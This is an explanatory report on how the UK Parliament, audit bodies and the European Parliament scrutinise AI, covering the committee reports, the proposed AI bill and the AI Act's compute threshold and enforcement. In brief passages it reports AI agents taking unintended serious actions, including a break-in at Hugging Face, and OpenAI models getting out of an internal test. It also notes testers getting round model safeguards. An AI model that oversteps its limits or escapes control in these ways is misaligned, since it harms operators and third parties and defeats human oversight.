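- Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) interviews specialists and publishes short briefings, which outside experts review. It published an explainer on AI in December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT.
- The European Parliament's panel, known as STOA, consists of MEPs who commission studies from outside researchers. It set up a centre for AI in 2019.
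- France's office, OPECST, has 18 deputies and 18 senators, who conduct the investigations and write the reports themselves. It reported on generative AI in November 2024.

The French method probably teaches members the most, while the British one produces briefings faster than a long study could. Inter-Parliamentary Union staff also list Estonia and South Korea among countries whose parliaments have in-house experts on science or the future.

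These offices can help members see when a company's published claim goes beyond its evidence, or when a witness treats a disputed point as settled. They do not normally test frontier models, and they rely heavily on published research and willing interviewees, so they are unlikely to know about results a company keeps secret. The AI Security Institute has far better technical access, but it is part of the government, and members hear about its findings only when officials or ministers choose to share them.

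### Audits and budgets

A national audit office checks whether the government spends public money properly and gets good value. It usually has a legal right to see departments' records, which most committees lack. In Britain, the National Audit Office reports to the Commons, and the Public Accounts Committee questions officials about its findings. The Public Accounts Committee (2025) examined AI in government, covering old computer systems, poor data, skills shortages, and how departments buy AI.

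Auditors can examine individual systems too. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used, and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. Such audits can reveal flaws in the design of a benefits system that a minister has told parliament is working well. Auditors have much less access to private developers. They can inspect the department's contract and the results of its tests, but usually not the model's training data, unless the contract gives them that right. Audits also take place after the government has spent the money.

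Members can use budgets to influence what governments do. The US Congress can withhold money from an agency or attach conditions to it. The Commons approves the government's spending requests, called estimates, but it cannot raise them on its own initiative and has not rejected one for more than a century. An MP who thinks a regulator needs more AI specialists must therefore persuade ministers to pay for them.

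Members can learn a lot from budget questions without access to secret AI models. They can ask how many specialists a regulator employs, how many systems those specialists inspected last year and how much the department paid its AI suppliers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's frozen budget, for example, gave MPs good reason to doubt that it could enforce existing law on AI.

### Laws that make people report back

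A parliament can require information by law, so that members do not have to keep asking for it. During debates on Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025, peers repeatedly tried to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The government resisted, and the Act instead required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Ministers can report only what they know, and the companies hold the training records. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers themselves to report serious safety incidents to the state, which must then give the legislature an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

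A review clause requires ministers to examine how a law is working by a certain date. A sunset clause makes the law, or part of it, expire unless parliament renews it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers and required a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep them. For AI, a similar clause would make ministers return to parliament with new evidence, so scrutiny would not have to wait for members to find time for another bill. But the vote can become a formality, and a government that loses its majority might let a useful safeguard lapse by accident.

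British departments are also expected to send the relevant committee an assessment of each Act three to five years after it becomes law. This post-legislative scrutiny can show whether a regulator has used its powers or whether companies have found a way around the rules. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double five to eight times before the department reported.

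### Do governments act on what committees recommend?

The main evidence comes from a 2011 study by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London. They examined the work of seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, British governments accepted about 40 per cent of committees' recommendations and carried out a similar share. Russell and Benton estimated that select committees as a whole produced almost 1,500 reports in those years, with about 19,000 recommendations and conclusions for central government.

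Many of the successes were modest. About 40 per cent of the recommendations asked for a small change or for an existing policy to continue, and these succeeded more often than average. But the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* reports that about a third of the calls for significant change also succeeded. Only around a fifth of the recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies.

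These figures do not show that the committees caused the changes. A minister may already have planned to do what a committee recommends, and a committee can improve its success rate by asking for less. The count also leaves out influence that never appears in a recommendation. Russell and Benton identified seven other kinds, including gathering evidence, changing ministers' priorities and "generating fear". Officials behave differently when they imagine having to defend a decision before a committee, and the Nuffield Foundation (2011) suggested that this might be the committees' main form of influence.

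The system has changed since then. MPs have elected most committee chairs since 2010, and in 2015 the chairs judged that the reforms had worked. Later academic research has been more cautious, partly because committees' influence is hard to measure. The original study also contains little about companies. A civil servant who makes a bad decision may have to face the same committee next year, whereas a foreign AI company can send a different policy director or nobody at all. Its executives may still fear bad publicity, but nobody has measured how much that affects their decisions about models.

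### Following up a safety claim

Suppose a company releases a new model and says its tests found it safe, but a British MP doubts this. The MP should first ask POST or a researcher in the House of Commons Library to read the company's published safety report. They may notice that it doesn't say who ran the tests or what result would have stopped the release.

The MP can then submit a written question asking whether the AI Security Institute tested the model beforehand. On past experience, an answer will take one or two weeks and may say only that the government doesn't comment on individual models. A letter from a committee chair to the institute's director is more likely to get a useful answer, as de Zoete's reply to Byrne showed. It could establish whether the institute had access, though probably not everything it found.

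The answer may be that the institute had no access, in which case only American officials could have helped the MP. In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the White House later reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan.

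If the doubt remains, the MP can try to persuade the committee to call the company, preferably on the same day as an independent researcher who has studied the model. The questions should be narrow, such as which tests the model failed, whether the company has changed it since, and who outside the company saw the full results. Even from a vague answer, members would at least learn which document to ask for next.

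Byrne's committee is in a dispute with Anthropic over a report on the speed of the company's research. METR wrote the report in October 2026 on how far AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic, and some passages were blacked out in the published version. Byrne asked for the full text. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this might be a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to keep it from a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

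If Anthropic agrees, members can judge the evidence for themselves, with whatever expert help they can find, but they cannot show it to the public. If it refuses, the committee can formally demand the report and complain to the House of Commons. The House could condemn the company, but it has no practical way to obtain a document held in San Francisco.

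## How did British parliamentary committees come to demand an AI law?

British law does not make frontier developers report to a regulator, so Byrne depends more on Anthropic's goodwill than he would if it did. In the autumn of 2026, his committee and the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for an Act that would require such reporting. Only two and a half years earlier, MPs who had studied the question for 19 months thought Britain could wait.

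### Ready to legislate, but not yet

In March 2023 the Conservative government chose to regulate AI without a new law or a new regulator. Under this "sectoral approach", it asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in their own fields. For instance, Ofcom would deal with AI on social media, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices.

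At first the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted a law quickly. In *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), it urged ministers to put a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, but they left it out. The committee also asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a systematic search for uses of AI that no regulator covers. In February 2024 the government agreed to carry one out, and Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, welcomed the decision.

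The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 23 May 2024, the day after the Prime Minister called a general election, and addressed it to whoever won. According to the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it now thought the sectoral approach was right, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators and the companies' voluntary promises failed to protect the public. In the report, the committee asked ministers to publish the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate.

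There was already evidence of weaknesses besides those in AISI's access to unreleased models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, had found that some uses of AI, including some by central government departments, had no regulator of their own. Lawyers it commissioned concluded that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people in those cases, Computer Weekly reported.

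The government was waiting for evidence of failure, and the gap analysis was supposed to look for it. In February 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, the science committee's new chair, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether anyone had finished the analysis. He replied that he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. His department had found one gap, in the law on chatbots, and was closing it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had searched for others, according to the transcript (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

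### The bill that Labour promised

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and made a similar commitment in its first King's Speech. Its reply to the science committee went further than the committee had. Ministers agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said they would soon publish a consultation on it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

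Ministers did not hold the consultation. In October 2025, witnesses from outside government told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had delayed it, and that the planned bill would have covered future models but not those already on sale. By October 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Parliament had passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used this power.

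The government's reply had also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its job. At present ministers can reorganise it without asking Parliament, and they changed its name in 2025. A statutory footing would not by itself give AISI any power over companies, and ministers had said the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with them.

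Narayan dropped even that promise in February 2026. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to reform its design, although he would keep the question under review. This was a fair defence at the time, since the institute had tested more than 30 models without any legal power. But Onwurah had a good reply, which was that the institute's testers had got round the safeguards of every system they examined and had no power to make a developer do anything about it.

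Seven months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to test it. A British law would not have settled the matter, because the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold their new models back, and the companies could hardly have obeyed both governments. Britain could have banned them from selling an untested model there, but British firms would then have gone without it too. But a legal duty would have made the consequences of withholding a model clear, while the companies faced none under the voluntary system.

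Other events strengthened the case for a law. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took serious actions that their operators had not intended, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the leading companies began asking for mandatory rules. The two committees that demanded a bill in 2026 had different members and subjects from Clark's, and each reached its conclusion separately, so this was not a case of one committee changing its mind.

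### The human rights committee's case

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to 12 members from both Houses, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before publishing its report on 14 September 2026. The committee concentrated on the rights to equal treatment, to privacy and to an effective remedy when something goes wrong. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and face scanning in public places.

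Its central complaint is that the law seldom reaches the developers of AI. Suppose a warehouse company buys a system that flags workers for disciplinary action, and it unfairly flags people who need breaks for a medical condition. The workers may be able to sue their employer, but the employer did not design the system, probably cannot inspect it, and may have signed a contract that leaves it liable. The developer could correct the fault for every customer at once, but the law puts little pressure on it to do so. Members thought that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass on liability in this way.

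The workers might also never learn that a machine had flagged them, and people are unlikely to use a right to a remedy if they do not know it applies. Members therefore wanted companies and public bodies to tell people when AI significantly affects them. They also wanted tighter rules on automated decisions. Having an official look at the machine's answer before it takes effect, known as a "human in the loop", would not be enough unless that person had a meaningful part in the decision. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day without reading the files would presumably not meet that standard.

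The committee proposed an AI bill that sorts systems by risk and sets heavier duties for the riskier ones. Companies at each stage, from design to use, would have to take reasonable steps to find and prevent harm, according to their role. The bill would ban some practices after a public consultation on the details. Candidates for a ban include subliminal techniques, some uses of biometric data, and the development of AI powerful enough to escape human control.

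A single independent body, established by law, would enforce all this. Mondaq lists its proposed powers:

- test and evaluate AI systems;
- approve or refuse high-risk systems before anyone supplies or uses them;
- stop a launch, or order a product off the market, if the risk is unacceptable;
- write binding codes of practice and punish those who break them;
- order remedies for individuals, who would not have to pay the cost of going to court.

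Prior approval would be the largest change, because the regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 had no power to refuse a new AI product. It would work best for systems with a known purpose. An inspector could test a facial recognition system on photographs of people of different ages and races, and refuse approval if the error rates differed too much. A general-purpose model is much harder to approve, because it may write birthday poems, screen job applicants and advise patients. The committee proposed dealing with powerful models separately. Their developers would have to submit each new model to AISI for testing, and AISI would be put on a statutory footing.

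AISI and the new body would overlap somewhat, because both would test systems. If AISI judged a model safe and a hospital then built a diagnostic tool on it, the new body would still have to consider the tool, and would need AISI's results to do so properly. Ministers would have to set out in the bill who shares what information.

Computer Weekly reported that, at the February hearing, Britain's regulators preferred a body to coordinate their work over a single super-regulator for AI. They have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, but their objection is sensible, because a general AI inspector may not understand the insurance questions raised by a system that sets premiums. Coordination is the minimum needed, though, since the committee's evidence shows that nobody does it now and that people harmed by AI have to work out for themselves which regulator to approach.

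### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee began with the economy, using estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Members argued that safety rules would help growth because people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

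The £400 billion is an upper estimate of what AI could add, and nobody has estimated how much of it depends on a safety law. Businesses may hold back because the software is expensive or unreliable, or because their staff do not know how to use it. Still, the argument is a reply to ministers who treat regulation only as an obstacle to growth.

Members then listed ten gaps in British protection. The table gives each gap and the change the committee wants, based on the report and SCL's account of it.

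| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | Ministers set limits on risk |
| No legal right of access to models | Developers give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| Weak controls before release | Rules for training, testing and a company's own use of a model |
| No required safety evidence | Independent scrutiny of high-risk systems before anyone deploys them |
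| No duty to report incidents | Mandatory reports, including near misses |
| No power to stop a model | A regulator can delay, ban or suspend it |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
| Unclear liability | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and redress for victims |
| Little protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

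The gaps depend on one another. Even a regulator with the power to stop a model would need incident reports from developers to learn of problems promptly, access to the model to judge safety claims, and a definition of when a model had gone too far. Members therefore warned against choosing one remedy and proposed five that would work together: targeted laws on known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

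They wanted ministers to bring in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause high-risk training and testing and to block releases. A major change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This rule deals with the pace of AI better than a single inspection would, because developers often improve a model after release, so an approval may be out of date within months.

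### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The committee gave the decision to ministers. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Speed limits work similarly. Engineers can estimate how many more people will die if the limit rises by ten miles an hour, but they cannot say how many deaths a quicker journey is worth. A politician has to take responsibility for that judgement, and the police enforce the limit.

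This is right in principle, because companies now decide how much danger the public will face, and voters cannot dismiss them. But ministers can be poor judges too. A government that has promised growth and wants a new data centre from a developer has a reason to set a lenient limit. It may also choose vague words, such as "serious harm", that leave the regulator unsure when to act.

How good the decision is therefore depends on what Parliament can see and vote on. The committee said that Parliament, companies and the public have a right to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. If the bill let ministers set limits by regulation, MPs could normally accept or reject the whole text but not amend it. Even that vote would be worthwhile only if they had AISI's evidence in good time. AISI would also have to be free to publish advice that a minister had rejected,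 so that members could tell whether the limit followed the evidence.

### How the two plans differ

| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Discrimination, surveillance, decisions people cannot challenge | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control |
| New regulator | One oversight body for AI | A safety regulator separate from AISI |
| AISI's role | Test powerful models that developers must submit | Give technical evidence to ministers |
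| Before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Verified safety evidence, with power to pause training |
| After release | Withdrawal, penalties, remedies for individuals | Suspension, and reassessment after major changes |

The human rights committee also wanted a law that included AISI, so both plans involve two bodies. The committees disagree over whether AISI should have to do compulsory testing. AISI depends on companies' openness and on the skilled people it can attract, and the business committee wanted to protect both. Companies may share more with a laboratory they trust than with an inspector. But they have sometimes withheld models, and if AISI cannot insist on seeing a new model, its advice may be based on an older one. It would be reasonable to leave decisions about punishment to another body while giving AISI a legal right to test models.

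The plans would also address different failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test, before any release. Approval at the point of sale would have come too late, although the human rights committee's duties on developers might have applied to the test. The business committee proposed a power to pause testing with such cases in mind, but it would probably not have helped here because OpenAI is an American company. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. A British order to stop training would mainly affect work that companies do in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London.

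The child benefit checks that wrongly treated parents as having left Britain involved no frontier model, and a pause in training would not have prevented the harm. Parents needed an explanation of how the tax authority had chosen them and a cheap way to challenge the result. The human rights committee's plan offers both. The business committee says less about them, though its report includes a chapter on digital rights.

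One Act could contain both sets of powers, but it would be long, and the committees' priorities would compete for time and money. If ministers wanted a shorter bill, incident reporting and a right of access for AISI would be a good place to start. The state cannot enforce much else without the information these would provide, and neither measure requires it to decide in advance which models are too dangerous.

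### Why have ministers preferred existing regulators?

In February 2026, Narayan gave the human rights committee the fullest defence of the government's approach. He argued, as the data protection regulator had three weeks earlier, that existing law applies whatever technology causes a harm. He added that regulators could do more about a specific risk, such as danger to children, than about AI in general.

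When Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, he replied that it was much more like the internet. Most regulators check after release whether a product has complied with the law, and AISI adds a check before release. He also argued that static rules might not suit a technology that changes quickly, and that the government could act faster by finding and closing particular gaps, as it was doing with chatbots.

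The comparison with the internet is partly right, because nobody could license every use of a general-purpose model. But it is also awkward for ministers, because the public had been using the web for about three decades when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and even then the Act did not fully cover chatbots. Narayan made a stronger argument when he described a new offence that makes developers directly liable for models that can produce child sexual abuse material. The offence shows that the government will regulate AI developers when it can identify the harm. The difficulty for the business committee is that the worst harms from frontier models may be ones that nobody has seen yet.

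Narayan, the minister, worried that offenders would automate faster than regulators, and mentioned a fund to help regulators build AI skills. For redress, he pointed to the courts, the data protection regulator and the online safety rules. Lord Murray, a member of the committee, doubted that these could cope if one faulty system harmed thousands of people at once, and Narayan agreed that the risk needed close watching.

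He also told the committee that international talks had moved on from "super long-term risk" to harms people were already experiencing, a shift he called helpful. By the end of November, his Prime Minister was warning MPs about AI that improves itself without human help.

The government first responded to the September report in general terms. A spokesperson said Britain had the best-resourced AI security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. Ministers then missed the mid-November deadline for a formal reply to the committee, and Privacy International joined other organisations in a letter of protest to Burnham and Narayan. Sobel complained that the government lacked a sense of urgency. Late replies are common in Westminster, and this one fell due while ministers were changing their position on AI, but the delay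 left the committee with no government reasoning to challenge.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out that new position before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He said he had spoken to the leading AI companies and that some of them believed governments had to intervene. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement, recorded in the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*:

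- people keep control of AI at every level, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne told Burnham that these echoed many of the business committee's principles, which was true of reporting and independent checks. But Burnham left out the regulator, the power to stop a model and the question of who sets the limits, which are the parts that would require a company to do something it had refused to do.

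Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and other countries will be able to use AISI's expertise. The Prime Minister will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. LBC reported that he admitted to MPs he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet.

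The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach nearly all the leading developers, which no British Act can do, but it would need both governments' consent. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has since used the word "guardrail" more favourably, and Burnham borrowed it from him at the hearing. AISI has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which gives Britain something to offer. But G20 leaders usually issue declarations, and a declaration would bind companies only if each country then passed its own law.

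The business committee had already asked the government to publish its objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, with negotiating priorities and named ministers. It also insisted that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. So far the government has moved faster abroad than at home. The compact has a target date, but ministers have still not introduced the bill that Labour promised in 2024.

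Britain has some reason to seek the international agreement first, because a law that applied only in Britain might persuade developers to launch elsewhere first and might need rewriting after a deal. But Britain would negotiate from a stronger position if it already required incident reports, because it could show other governments that the rule works and what it costs. A year is also a long time for AISI to have no power to see a model when its developer refuses access.

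As of early December 2026, the British government has no AI bill before Parliament. AISI still relies on the companies' cooperation, and the human rights committee is still waiting for commitments. Ministers are due to reply to the business committee by about 18 January 2027. Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, thinks pressure for a single law will grow whichever approach ministers choose, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The business committee is collecting evidence on a global convention and comparing the protections in the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with what witnesses have told it.

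## How has the European Parliament tried to write rules that keep up?

The European Union already has several of the powers that British committees asked for in autumn 2026. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to an advanced AI model, tell its developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These powers come from the AI Act, which members of the European Parliament (MEPs) helped to write between 2021 and 2024. The negotiators tried to design the Act so that parts of it could be changed without a new law.

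### What can MEPs do to a law?

MEPs cannot propose a law, so they had to wait for the Commission's draft. Once a draft arrives, they have much more power than a Commons select committee. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, each amend the text, and it becomes law only if both accept the same version. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Commission. The Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead its work on the law, and then votes on the result.

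Most MEPs therefore have their main influence before the trilogues, when the Parliament decides its negotiating position. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the negotiated changes to the AI Act came to a final vote in June 2026 as a single amendment, and the Parliament adopted no others. A member who disliked one article had to accept or reject the whole deal.

### From the first draft to a law in force

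The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, classified AI systems by use. A few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, would bring duties on data, documentation and human supervision, while most other uses would bring few or none.

This scheme assumes that a product has a known purpose, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later, had many. The Council had almost finished its own version of the law by then and adopted it six days after the release, leaving most of the detail on general-purpose systems for the Commission to settle later.

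Being further behind turned out to be useful for the Parliament. On 14 June 2023 MEPs voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that put duties on the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, register their models and, for generative AI, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

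That November France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they preferred codes of conduct to binding rules for these models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. In December the negotiators reached a compromise with two levels of rules. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, would have to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

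| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes for rules on foundation models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a final text | 32 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans begin to apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
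| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | 87 |

MEPs responded to ChatGPT in less than seven months, which is quick for a legislature, but another 37 months passed before the Commission could enforce the resulting rules. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that AI models could complete would have doubled more than five times in that period. Some of this delay was meant to give companies time to prepare. The Commission also got some benefit from the rules before it could punish anyone. From August 2025, developers had to notify it of their most advanced models, and its AI Office, which supervises these models, discussed their risk assessments with them.

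### Which parts can change without a new law?

The AI Act has some of the capacity for self-correction that Marchant thought was needed to deal with the pacing problem. The best-known example is the threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. One argument for this measure is that developers can work it out before training a model, when they can't yet test the model's abilities.

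Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a fixed threshold goes out of date. In December 2023 only a few models were above the threshold, probably including GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Three years at that rate would make the largest training runs 125 times bigger, so the threshold now covers models well behind the frontier. A compute threshold can also miss capable smaller models.

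The Commission can deal with both problems. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it must change the threshold or add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by a law. MEPs can veto the act, normally within three months, but cannot amend it. In late July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, more than two and a half years after the negotiators chose it.

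The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The alert can help catch models that officials have missed, but the Commission still decides whether to designate them.

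Codes of practice supply the Act's detail. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models in consultation with companies and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and only three weeks before developers' duties began. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it another way. MEPs could comment on the code but not vote on it. In December 2024 Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who had helped negotiate the Act, said that some measures in the first draft needed to be clearer and stronger, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

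### What has the first review found?

Article 112 of the Act also sets a timetable for reviews. Each year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and report to the Parliament and the Council. Wider reports are due in 2028 and 2029, including on whether the AI Office needs more power and whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. An assessment of enforcement is due in 2031.

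The European Commission adopted the first annual review on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act came into force. For the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted governments, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved closer study.

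The one clear gap the officials found was that the Act did not ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban these systems 13 days earlier. The incidents in the review all occurred before June 2025, so it did not cover the scandal that had pushed politicians to act, in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made such images.

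The review also shows that the Commission can update little of the Act by itself. It can add a high-risk use only within eight areas the law already names, such as education and policing. Several respondents worried about chatbots that offer emotional support, but most of these fit none of the listed uses, and the Commission decided to collect more evidence. Banning a practice always takes a new law. One government suggested a ban on AI systems designed to produce malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws covered the risk sufficiently and marked it for monitoring. Laws against hacking may be sufficient for the criminals, but they put few duties on the company that trains a model.

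In an example of Collingridge's dilemma, most governments told the Commission it was too early to change either list because they had no experience enforcing the rules.

### What happens when a model crosses the threshold?

Suppose a European company plans to train a general-purpose model on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. In practice, each chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The cluster would then perform 8 × 10^18 a second, or about 7 × 10^23 a day. Training would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations on the fifteenth day and finish at about 4 × 10^25.

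The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Pinsent Masons points out that the company will normally know before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The AI Office could therefore receive the notice before the model exists.

The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do. The company might show, for instance, that the training run went badly and that the model performs worse than many models below the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk and goes on a public list. The Commission can also designate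 a model if the company says nothing.

The developer must then test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found. The AI Office first discusses this work with the developer. If that fails, it can demand documents or access to the model. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2026, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the time limit. The office can bring in independent experts to test the model. It can then order the developer to reduce risks, restrict sales, and impose fines. For a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

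The procedure fills several of the gaps that the British business committee listed, such as access to models and incident reports. It does not require approval before release, so a company that notifies the Commission on time and does its own tests can put the model on sale without waiting for an answer. The Act's effectiveness depends heavily on how quickly the AI Office notices a problem and how many specialists it has.

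The threshold is also very low for the largest companies. If Colossus 2 devoted all its capacity to one training run with the same efficiency, the run would pass 10^25 in under five hours. Companies don't use their data centres like this, but the comparison shows why crossing the threshold no longer helps much to identify the most dangerous models.

### Does EU law do anything about concentration?

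The AI Act is a product safety law and does not limit how much compute a company can own. It helps smaller companies a little by requiring developers to give technical information to businesses that build products on their models. Since July 2026 those businesses have been able to complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if they think a developer has broken the rules. However, a start-up that depends on one developer may hesitate to report it.

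The Digital Markets Act deals with the market power of "gatekeepers", very large companies that control services such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. They may not, for example, rank their own products above rivals' in search results, or combine users' personal data across services without consent. The Commission does not have to prove harm in each case, so it can act faster than under ordinary competition law.

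Legislators agreed on the Digital Markets Act in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but not generative AI as such. A chatbot might come under the Act if a gatekeeper builds it into its search engine, while a similar chatbot from a company like OpenAI might not. Andreas Schwab, the German MEP who chairs the Parliament's monitoring group on the Act, asked the Commission in January 2025 to clarify the position of AI and cloud services. Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* that Schwab also wanted more enforcement staff to match the gatekeepers' many lawyers. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Act.

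On chips and data centres, MEPs have mostly had to ask the Commission to act. In January 2026 they adopted an own-initiative resolution on technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure, which the Parliament's industry committee had worked on during 2025. It called on the Commission to identify and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, partly by building up European chips, cloud services and AI, and partly through public purchasing.

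The EU's main compute project, announced in 2025, is a plan for up to five "gigafactories", publicly backed data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If each chip did the work of three H100s, the five centres together would match 1.5 million H100s. OpenAI alone was using more than that in December 2025, by Epoch AI's best estimate. Governments set the rules for the body that runs the EU's supercomputing programme, and the treaty requires them only to consult the Parliament.

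### How do MEPs watch the people enforcing the Act?

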